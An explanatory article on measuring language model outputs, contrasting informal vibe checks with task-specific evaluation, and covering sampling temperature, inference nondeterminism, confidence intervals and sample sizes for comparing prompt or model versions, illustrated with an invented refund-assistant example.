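# Vibe checks, generic metrics and task-specific measurement of language model outputs

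## What is the difference between a vibe check and a measurement?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing until it predicts well how a passage continues, and this skill also lets it summarise, translate, answer questions and write code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A prompt is the text given to the model, such as a question, instructions or whole documents. An application combines the model with ordinary software that writes part of the prompt, looks up documents, connects the model to tools such as an order database, and shows the reply to a user.

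In an invented example, a shop runs a support assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds. The assistant must correctly state that customers have 30 days to return an item, and it must pass any refund above $100 to a human employee.

A vibe check is an informal judgement of a model or application, based on trying some inputs and reading the outputs, with no fixed sample, criterion or count. The assistant's developer does one after rewriting the prompt, by typing in five refund questions, reading the replies and deciding that they look fine. The habit is common, at least among technical people. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical practitioners. It found that 82% had judged a model this way, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its published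 scores suggested. The volunteers were recruited through social media, so the percentages don't generalise to users at large.

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test with defined inputs, a rule for judging the outputs, and a recorded result. For the refund assistant, it could be a file of refund questions, the rule that a reply must give the limit as 30 days, and a log of which replies passed. The same input can produce different outputs, so a tester may run each question several times. Each run is a trial. A trace is the full record of one interaction, including its messages, retrieved documents, tool calls and final answer. Someone who reads many traces will notice that some mistakes recur. A failure mode is a recurring mistake that has a name, such as "gives an outdated return limit" or "approves a large refund without a human".

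### Testing a model and testing an application

People use "eval" for two different activities. One is running a benchmark, a shared set of tasks for comparing general-purpose models, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond or the complex command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. The other is testing a particular application.

*AI Evals*, by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar on hamel.dev, uses an order-cancellation agent to show how a general benchmark differs from a task-specific test. (An agent is an application in which the model acts through tools, often over many steps.) A useful test of this agent would check whether it picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer the order was cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond is little evidence of either, because the benchmark doesn't use the company's systems. The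 score can still help a team choose a promising model to start from.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, draws the same distinction in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In the guide, testing an agent means testing the model together with the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. The guide also separates the transcript of a trial from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may tell the user at the end of a conversation that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

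The refund assistant can fail in a way that no test of the model alone would reveal. If the document search returns last year's policy page, which gave customers 14 days, even a model that reads the page perfectly will tell customers they have 14 days. The same model will answer correctly if it gets the current page. Conversely, a model with a mediocre science score may handle refunds without error.

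For many teams, the surrounding software is also the part they can change. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. Fourteen of them used an off-the-shelf model without further training.

A team that tests its whole application still has to decide what to score. A generic metric is a ready-made score for any application. Some generic metrics, such as ROUGE and BERTScore, compare an output with a reference answer, which is an example of a correct output. Others rate outputs for helpfulness, coherence or hallucination. But a coherent, courteous reply can still get the limit wrong. A task-specific evaluation takes its criteria from what counts as success or failure in one application, such as whether the reply said 30 days and whether the $140 request reached an employee.

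### Four marks of a measurement

A judgement about outputs becomes a measurement when it has a sample chosen by a rule, a stated criterion, a recorded result and an estimate of error. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template that covers most of these: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". The shop might measure the share (amount) of wrongly stated limits (concept) in the assistant's replies (instances) to the refund questions customers sent in November (population).

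The sampling rule connects the replies someone reads to the replies they want to know about. One such rule is to take a random hundred of November's refund conversations. Typing whatever comes to mind follows no such rule, and the direction of the resulting error depends on who is typing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that wants to know how often a search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use, but samples from red teaming, where people try to provoke bad outputs. That team will vastly overestimate the problem. The refund developer probably underestimates theirs, because someone who knows the policy tends to ask clear questions about it.

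Criteria are hard to state precisely. "The reply is good" is too vague. "The reply states the 30-day limit" is much better, but it doesn't settle whether "about a month" passes, or whether a reply should fail if it gives 30 days but counts them from the wrong date. Anthropic suggests a practical standard, which is that two experts in the subject, working independently, should reach the same verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues, who build on work in political science, separate the definition of a concept from the procedure for labelling examples of it. A team can get either one wrong, because it may not have decided what counts as a correct statement of the limit, or it may have decided but given its reviewers instructions that leave out part of that definition.

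The recorded result is the simplest of the four, but it is important. If the inputs, outputs and verdicts are on file, a colleague can dispute a verdict, and the team can run the same questions again after the next change. Without these records, according to Anthropic, developers can only guess and check when users report that an agent feels worse after an update.

The demand for an estimate of error is much older than language models. The US standards institute, NIST, considers a measurement result incomplete without a quantitative statement of its uncertainty, according to its policy in *Statements of Uncertainty Associated with Measurement Results*. Its scientists conventionally report a value *y* as *y* ± *U*, where *U* is usually twice the combined standard uncertainty (the estimated standard deviation of the result, taking all sources of uncertainty into account). The policy binds only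 NIST, but the same reasoning applies to the shop. Nine correct replies out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, but the larger sample justifies much more confidence in that figure.

A number can have all four marks and still be the wrong thing to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't help anyone decide what to measure or what decision the result should inform. Researchers use the term construct validity for a separate question, whether a score measures the property it is named for.

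### A difference of degree

The four marks don't cleanly separate vibe checks from formal studies. In *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, Vivek Haldar argues that formal studies can lack them too. He thinks human evaluation, in which a company pays many people to judge outputs subjectively, is hardly different from a vibe check, in which a developer runs a few inputs and does the same. He recommends that companies that doubt this put the project's leads in a room and go through a small set of past human ratings one by one, about half of them positive and half negative. He predicts that the leads will disagree with the rater and with each other.

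Haldar argues that language model outputs are hard to measure because of the kind of work the models do. A spam filter's false alarms can be counted, but summaries have no comparable error rate, because one application needs them to stress certain points and another needs them to stay within a certain length. He recommends a more structured vibe check that uses a small representative set of inputs (tens are enough to get "pretty far", he writes) and a written list of the properties a good output should have.

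He offers experience but no counts, and he overstates the case a little. He is right that hiring more raters doesn't supply a missing criterion. But the leads in his exercise can argue with the raters only because somebody kept the ratings. Those records also let a company calculate how often its raters disagree, which it can't do from a lone developer's impression.

Published research gives him a good deal of support. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge long generated texts. Nearly every paper named the qualities its raters judged, but only about half included the guidelines given to raters. The typical study had three raters. Of the papers with more than one, about half reported how far the raters agreed. None used a power analysis, the standard calculation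 of how many cases a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Some authors will have done more than they reported, but Mei and colleagues also gave credit for any information, however thin.

Automating the scoring does not fix this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks defined the ability they tested, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Sampling was weaker, because many benchmarks reused material that was easy to get, which can bias a score in ways that are hard to see. For example, questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, use numbers that suit mental arithmetic, so a good result on them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

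| | Vibe check | Human rating studies (Mei and colleagues) | Benchmarks (Bean and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample chosen by a rule | Whatever the tester thinks of | 85% report the sample size; none derive it from a power analysis | 17.1% use some random sampling; 12.3% use only readily available data |
| Stated criterion | In the tester's head | 98% name the qualities judged; about half give guidelines | 78.2% define what they measure |
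| Recorded result | Often a remembered impression | Ratings, summarised in a paper | Scores; 81.3% use exact matching against a correct answer, at least in part |
| Estimate of error | None | 9% report statistical metrics | 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |

The formal methods do best on the criterion and worst on the error, where most are not much better than the refund developer with five questions. This is consistent with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST invited comments on draft guidance for automated benchmarks in January 2026.

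Companies with live applications rely heavily on human judgement too. Of the 31 practitioners who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74% relied on people to check outputs, and 52% used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, 15 of which had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Their work was not all vibe checking, since some ran A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users and can have all four marks. Human checking sometimes meant that an engineer approved each action before it took effect. This may well prevent harm, but it is a measurement only if somebody counts the rejections.

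Vibe checks also vary in how systematic they are. Hugging Face's *Let's talk about LLM evaluation* (2024) calls them mostly anecdotal and highly prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one is looking for, but also points to a hobbyist who publishes his comparisons very systematically. Some of the people surveyed by Itzhak and colleagues keep a stock of favourite test prompts, or repeat a prompt to see whether the answer is consistent. The same researchers tried to make the personal part of a vibe check explicit. They described four kinds of programmer, from beginner to advanced, had a language model reword standard coding problems to suit each one, and had LLM judges choose between two models' answers from that programmer's point of view. In several match-ups the preferred model changed, while rewordings that were not personal mostly left the ranking unchanged. The users were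 simulated, so this is suggestive at best, but it makes it plausible that two vibe checkers who disagree sometimes just have different needs, and that a stated criterion can include those needs.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, tests new ones by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. He calls this benchmark "deeply unscientific". It became so well known that people wondered whether AI companies were training their models to draw that exact picture, and Willison occasionally checked by asking for other animals on other vehicles. In July 2026 he reported on a more thorough test by Dylan Castillo, who combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts. Castillo ran each prompt three times through seven models, which produced 1,008 drawings, and graded them with help from two other models. A model trained for the pelican picture should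 draw it better than its pelicans on other vehicles and its other animals on bicycles would predict. Castillo found no evidence of this in any of the seven. GLM-5.2, whose first pelican on a bicycle had caught his eye, came closest, but its advantage was small and not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance variation between drawings.

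## Why does the same prompt give different outputs?

One model's drawings of the same pelican vary by chance mostly because language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and most services choose each token partly at random.

### From scores to words

Suppose a customer tells the refund assistant that her jacket arrived 29 days ago, and asks whether she can still return it. The model processes the whole prompt and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *i* has the score *y*ᵢ, its probability is

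*p*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. Then the model computes new scores for the longer text, and so on until it produces a token that marks the end.

Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of coming first, "Yes" with a score of 3 and "Unfortunately" with a score of 2. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 narrows it to 62% and 38%. The formula divides by the temperature, so the temperature can't be 0. Software instead treats 0 as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

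The first token matters so much because every later score depends on it, so one unlucky draw can make the whole reply wrong. Given the same policy and question, a reply that starts with "Yes" will probably go on to explain how to send the jacket back, while one that starts with "Unfortunately" will probably explain why the shop can't accept it.

The services that developers use leave a lot of this randomness in. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 by default. Developers who wanted repeatable tests used to set it to 0, but many recent models don't allow that. Anthropic has rejected non-default temperatures since Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't permit. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports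 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon ignores the setting.

A model can ignore the temperature setting without returning an error, which is worse for a tester than an error message. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) sent GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5, which the model doesn't support, through an intermediary service. The service accepted the request and the model used its own default. A developer can therefore set the temperature to 0 and still get randomly sampled outputs. This is not rare, since *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of the 205 models in a catalogue had no temperature control.

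### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so identical scores always lead to identical text. But the scores can change slightly from run to run.

Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,230, get 1,234 and round to 1,230. Adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would then add 8 to 1,230, get 1,238 and round to 1,240.

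*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that varying outputs have little to do with the unpredictable order in which the many parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work, though this is a popular explanation. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU a thousand times, the results matched to the last bit. The operations that a language model uses to generate text normally give identical results when repeated in this way.

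The lab attributes the differences to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. To keep the hardware busy, the software splits its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition. The rounding in one user's reply therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. No text leaks from one user to another. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no single user can arrange that.

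The lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

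The fix slows generation. On a smaller model, with one GPU and 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each, the standard software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved component took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The lab had not put much effort into optimising the fix, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast it could become.

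An earlier result from *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) fits this account. Atil, Aykent and colleagues suspected that outputs varied because of the optimizations services use to run models faster. When they ran a small Llama model on their own GPUs without those optimizations, its outputs were deterministic.

Rounding errors are tiny, but they can change a word. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) explain when this happens. They ran four models on four types of GPU, 50 times per configuration, with each prompt processed alongside others in batches of 2 to 16, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, while roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. The 90% figure slightly overstates the stability of the outputs, because most of the ten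 tokens had almost no chance of being selected. The movement was concentrated among tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with batch size.

This follows from the softmax formula. If two tokens each have a 50% probability, adding 0.1 to one token's score raises its probability to 52.5%. If a token is already at 99%, the same addition raises it only to 99.1%. Under greedy decoding, rounding can change the text only where the top two candidates are almost tied, as they must have been for the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. Longer answers contain more of these near-ties.

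Fu and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate how much an answer might vary using the token probabilities from a single run. This requires access to those probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide for its GPT-6 models when reasoning is on.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

The answer depends a great deal on whether one compares the text, the answer it contains, or the average score over many questions.

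Atil and colleagues gave five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, eight multiple-choice tasks. They ran every task ten times at temperature 0. On a logic task with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o produced the same text in all ten runs for only 37% of the questions, yet it chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of them. On college mathematics its text was never the same ten times running, and its chosen option was the same for only half of the questions. The first task would look unstable to anyone comparing texts, though it is stable in every way that a human reader would care about. (A program that expects the answer in a fixed format may care about the wording too.)

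The accuracy of actual runs differed by up to 15%. The paper also reports a gap of up to 70% between best-case and worst-case performance, but no run performed that well or that badly. The best case counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst case counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. The gap is therefore the share of questions that some runs got right and others got wrong, not the difference in accuracy between two runs.

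In a more recent study of open-ended prompts, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent requests such as "Provide advice for someone starting a vegetable garden" to gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and to a Llama model on a local GPU, 20 or 30 times each. She then divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. At temperature 0, this ratio was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both, so almost every run produced a new text.

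A score of 0.24 corresponds to about five different texts in 20 runs, though one of them may have appeared in most of the runs. Nicholson takes the score to mean that the model gives a different output about a quarter of the time, which isn't quite right, because even 20 identical texts would score 0.05 for the one distinct text. It is also unclear why the Llama model's output varied at all. The model ran with a batch size of 1, so other people's requests can't explain the variation, and Atil and colleagues saw none in their own local test. Nicholson compared words, so her numbers don't measure how often the advice itself changed.

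The differences between outputs often don't matter. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of a program per experiment at temperature 0. The versions differed in things like variable names and comments, and all were fully correct. For business software, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) sensibly proposes checking whether the runs differ in any property the process depends on. A shop, for example, can ignore whether the model writes "30 days" or "thirty days", but not whether it passes a $140 refund to an employee or pays it out.

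A steady average score can hide changes in a model's individual answers. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) gave several models a general knowledge test ten times at each of three temperatures. At temperature 0.7, a small Llama 3 model averaged 63.4% correct, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.4 percentage points. Yet it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 62% of the questions. On the rest, its answers varied more, but the gains and losses in correct answers roughly cancelled out.

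Larger models were much more consistent. The three medium-sized ones, with 50 to 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), answered between 87% and 99% of the questions consistently. Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is mainly an issue for small models. This is plausible for multiple-choice questions, but three models is a small sample and the task allows only four answers. When a model is inconsistent, the shop's average can stay at 90% from day to day while two customers with the same question get opposite answers. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that in many countries this may count as deception or discrimination.

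Applications that chain several model calls need each call to be more stable. Atil and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system in which four classifiers, each 95% stable, decide in turn where the conversation goes next. If they vary independently, all four behave as expected only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), even without counting ordinary mistakes. In an agent, an early difference can also lead to a different search or tool call, so later steps start from different information.

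### When the input changes

In a live application, the model's input almost never stays the same. The model receives the customer's question together with the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the software has retrieved, and each of these can change the reply. This effect, called context dependence, would exist even if identical inputs always produced identical outputs.

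Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, measured variation between runs and between prompts. They asked GPT-5 to write 258 test cases for 43 requirements in Alloy, a language for describing software designs. Three runs with the same prompt, which included several example test cases, each had a success rate close to 96%, and 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases each time. With only one example the success rate fell to 79%, and with none it fell to 46%. They ran these two weaker prompts only once each, but the drops are too large for variation between runs to plausibly explain. Most of the extra failures were errors in Alloy's unusual syntax, which the examples had shown the model.

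Smaller changes to the prompt matter too. When Nicholson replaced words with synonyms or rephrased the request at temperature 0, her measure for gpt-4o-mini rose from 0.24 to 0.57. Again, this counts texts and doesn't show that the answers got worse, and a different question may deserve a somewhat different reply. But customers' wording varies far more than it did in these tests. One customer asks "can I return this?", while another writes three angry paragraphs about a zip and mentions the purchase date in the middle.

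The output also depends on the conversation so far. If a customer said five messages ago that the jacket was a gift, the assistant has to consider that when she asks about "my refund". Retrieved documents can cause worse errors, as the old policy page that gave customers 14 days did. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its predecessors but can also be more sensitive to its context. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file, which holds instructions for a particular kind of task, may make the model stop work early. A developer who leaves those files out of a test is not testing the assistant with the context it has in use.

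Switching to a different version of the model can also change the outputs, even if the prompt stays the same. Anthropic's guide for developers who switch between versions of Claude lists many such changes. Opus 4.7 interprets instructions more literally than Opus 4.6, uses tools less often and has a less warm tone. Opus 5 writes longer replies by default than earlier Opus models. It also reasons before answering unless the developer turns this off, whereas Opus 4.7 answered the same request without reasoning. Only some of these changes will be improvements for the shop, and it can't tell which ones from last month's test results.

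Users can stay on an old model version only while the provider keeps offering it. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested two Gemini 3 models, then repeated the tests at a different temperature, with 30 runs per question. Google had withdrawn one of the models on March 9, so the second round used its successor with the closest available settings. For that model, any difference between the two rounds mixes the effect of temperature with the effect of a new model. The three questions that the paper singles out as difficult remained difficult at both temperatures.

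### What there is to measure

A reply is one draw from the distribution of possible replies to an input, and that input is one draw from the distribution of inputs the application receives. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability, across repeated runs, that the assistant's reply to input *x* fails. The failure rate the shop cares about is the average of *f*(*x*), weighted by how often customers send each input.

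Suppose that 80% of refund conversations are simple and fail 1% of the time, while the other 20% involve gifts or damaged goods and fail 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. A developer who runs one simple question 1,000 times will see about ten failures and estimate the rate at 1%, about a seventh of the true rate. Running 1,000 different customer questions once each would give about 68 failures and roughly the right rate. But running each question only once wouldn't show whether a particular question fails every time or only sometimes, which the developer needs to know to fix the problem, so it makes sense to repeat some of the questions.

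The result also applies only to the period and version tested. If the shop starts selling furniture, or the provider replaces the model, the distribution changes and the old rate may no longer hold.

### Would deterministic serving solve the problem?

Thinking Machines Lab rejects the "defeatism" of treating a little extra randomness as harmless in systems that are already probabilistic. The lab has a point, at least for teams that run their own models and can accept the slowdown. With deterministic serving, a developer can reproduce a wrong reply exactly and look for the cause. If the output changes after an edit to the software, the edit caused the change. The lab also used exact repeatability to make the text a model generates during training match the calculations used to train it, which kept training stable.

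But it only fixes the reply to one exact input. Combined with greedy decoding, it turns every *f*(*x*) into 0 or 1, so each input either always succeeds or always fails. The shop still has to find out which inputs fail, and its customers will keep sending new ones. The model might always answer "Can I still return this?" correctly but always get "Is it too late to send this back?" wrong. The shop would learn no more about the second question from a thousand identical replies to the first than from one.

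Greedy decoding can even make the measurement worse. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites researcher Evan Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may just move the variation from between runs to between questions, where repeated runs can't average it out. In a true/false example, going from temperature 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller also warns that the lower temperature can bias the result. For example, at temperature 0, the assistant always starts its reply to the customer with the jacket with "Yes", so a test at that setting would record no failures. If the live assistant runs at temperature 1, it starts with "Unfortunately" 27% of the time.

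## How much can a handful of outputs show?

Suppose the refund assistant answers 5% of customers' questions wrongly. Its developer picks ten questions at random from last month's conversations, runs each one once and reads the replies. The probability that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the developer will probably see no problem. With only five questions, the probability rises to 77%.

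If a developer reads ten replies and all of them are good, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. When the failure rate is *p*, all ten replies will be good with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. If the rate were any higher, the developer would have seen a bad reply more than 95% of the time.

To find how many replies it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

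*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1%, this gives 299 replies. When *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. This also works in reverse, so a hundred good replies in a row rule out failure rates above about 3%.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 5 replies | In 10 replies | In 50 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
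| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99% | 14 |
| 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 5 |

A quick look at a few outputs is a good way to find common failures, but not rare ones. Whether the rare ones matter depends on how much harm they do. The shop can tolerate a clumsy sentence in 1% of replies, but probably not paying out 1% of its large refunds without asking a human.

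### An interval for a pass rate

One bad reply among the ten proves that the assistant can fail, but leaves the failure rate very uncertain. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If a method for 95% intervals works properly, its ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. If a share *p̂* of *n* replies passes, the interval is

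*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

For nine passes out of ten, the normal-approximation 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 71% to 109%. For ten out of ten, it runs from 100% to 100%, as if the developer had shown that the assistant never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these absurd cases point to a wider problem. The formula estimates the uncertainty from the observed pass rate, so a lucky sample makes the assistant look better and the result look more certain. If the developer reads 20 replies from the assistant that fails 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that all 20 will pass, and the supposed 95% interval will then exclude the true rate. In their simulations, with true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the textbook intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.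 The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also did badly on small samples.

One method they recommend is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from that candidate rate instead of the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

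Nine passes out of ten now give an interval of 60% to 98%, and ten out of ten give 72% to 100%. For 900 out of 1,000, the interval is 88.0% to 91.7%. Their other recommendation is a Bayesian interval, which treats all pass rates as equally likely beforehand and takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. For ten out of ten, this gives 71.5% to 99.8%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook method, but with large benchmarks in mind. For a score of 900 out of 1,000, the textbook method and Wilson's differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the choice between them only matters for small tests. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name an exact size at which the textbook method becomes safe, because it depends too much on context. Wilson's method takes no extra effort, so there is little reason to use the textbook method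 on a small test.

Later simulations support this choice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared methods on samples of 15 to 100 items. It also recommended Wilson for a single pass rate, and it found that bootstrap intervals were almost always overconfident. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Many AI companies draw error bars of one standard error in their published charts. According to Arawjo's essay *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, so readers should roughly double its width.

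### Comparing two versions

Developers often care less about the pass rate itself than about whether their last change improved it, which is much harder to measure. Suppose that a new prompt raises the assistant's pass rate from 80% to 85%, and the developer tries each version on ten random questions. The new version will score higher only about half the time. The two versions will tie 23% of the time, and the old version will score higher the other 27%.

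To plan a better test, the developer has to choose two error rates. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Statisticians call the second number the test's power. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

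independent questions. For 80% and 85% this is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or roughly 900 per version. The difference appears squared in the denominator, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions.

Some of the noise comes from one version getting easier questions than the other. The developer can remove this noise by giving both versions the same questions and looking at the difference on each one, which is called pairing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for pass/fail results, which subtracts 2*ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) from the term in square brackets, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two versions' results. At a correlation of 0.5, the number of questions needed drops from 900 to about 450.

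It helps to count the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two versions' results were unrelated, then out of every 100 questions the new version would correct 17 of the old version's errors and make 12 new ones. At a correlation of 0.5, it would correct about ten and make about five. The net gain is five either way, but it's easier to detect when fewer results change.

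The more closely the two versions' scores are correlated, the fewer questions a paired test needs. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks, which would put the shop's requirement between 275 and 635 questions. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to meet the usual standard for a gap of the size displayed. Kotawala also warns that users of three popular sample-size calculators can easily end up with only half the questions they need, by multiplying the per-version number by 1 − *ρ* to account for pairing.

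For a small paired test, Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's interval, which adds one each to the numbers of fixed and broken questions and two to the total. Suppose a new prompt fixes eight of 50 questions and breaks three. The observed gain is ten percentage points, but the interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 23. The developer may still keep the new prompt, since it's more likely to be better than worse, but the test hasn't established that it's better.

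Random variation can produce a difference in scores even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent's score ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A team that ran that agent once before a change and once after could easily have reported a three-point improvement that didn't exist.

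### More questions or more runs?

Rerunning the questions is the obvious answer to that kind of variation, and it helps up to a point. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part between questions and a part within them. If *f*(*x*) is again the probability that a reply to question *x* fails, and the developer runs *n* random questions *K* times each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

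[variance of *f*(*x*) + (average of *f*(*x*)(1 − *f*(*x*))) / *K*] / *n*

The first term exists because some questions are harder than others, and the second because a model can succeed on a question in one run and fail on it in the next. Running each question more times shrinks only the second term, while adding questions shrinks both.

Miller considers a case in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running each question twice cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and running it six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

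Assume again that the refund assistant fails 1% of the time on 80% of questions and 30% of the time on the other 20%, for an overall failure rate of 6.8%. The shop can do at most 1,000 runs.

| How the shop uses 1,000 runs | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 questions, once each | 0.8 points |
| 100 questions, 10 times each | 1.4 points |
| 10 questions, 100 times each | 3.7 points |
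| 1 question, 1,000 times | 11.6 points |

The last row is worse than it looks, because each question fails either 1% or 30% of the time, and none fails at the overall rate of 6.8%. Reruns still help when questions are scarce. If the shop has only 100 questions, running each one ten times instead of once lowers the standard error from 2.5 to 1.4 percentage points.

Repeated runs also make pairing more effective. Pairing removes only the differences between questions, because the random variation in individual runs is independent between the two versions. In the refund example, most of the variance lies within questions, so even two single runs of the same version would have a correlation of only 0.21. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5.

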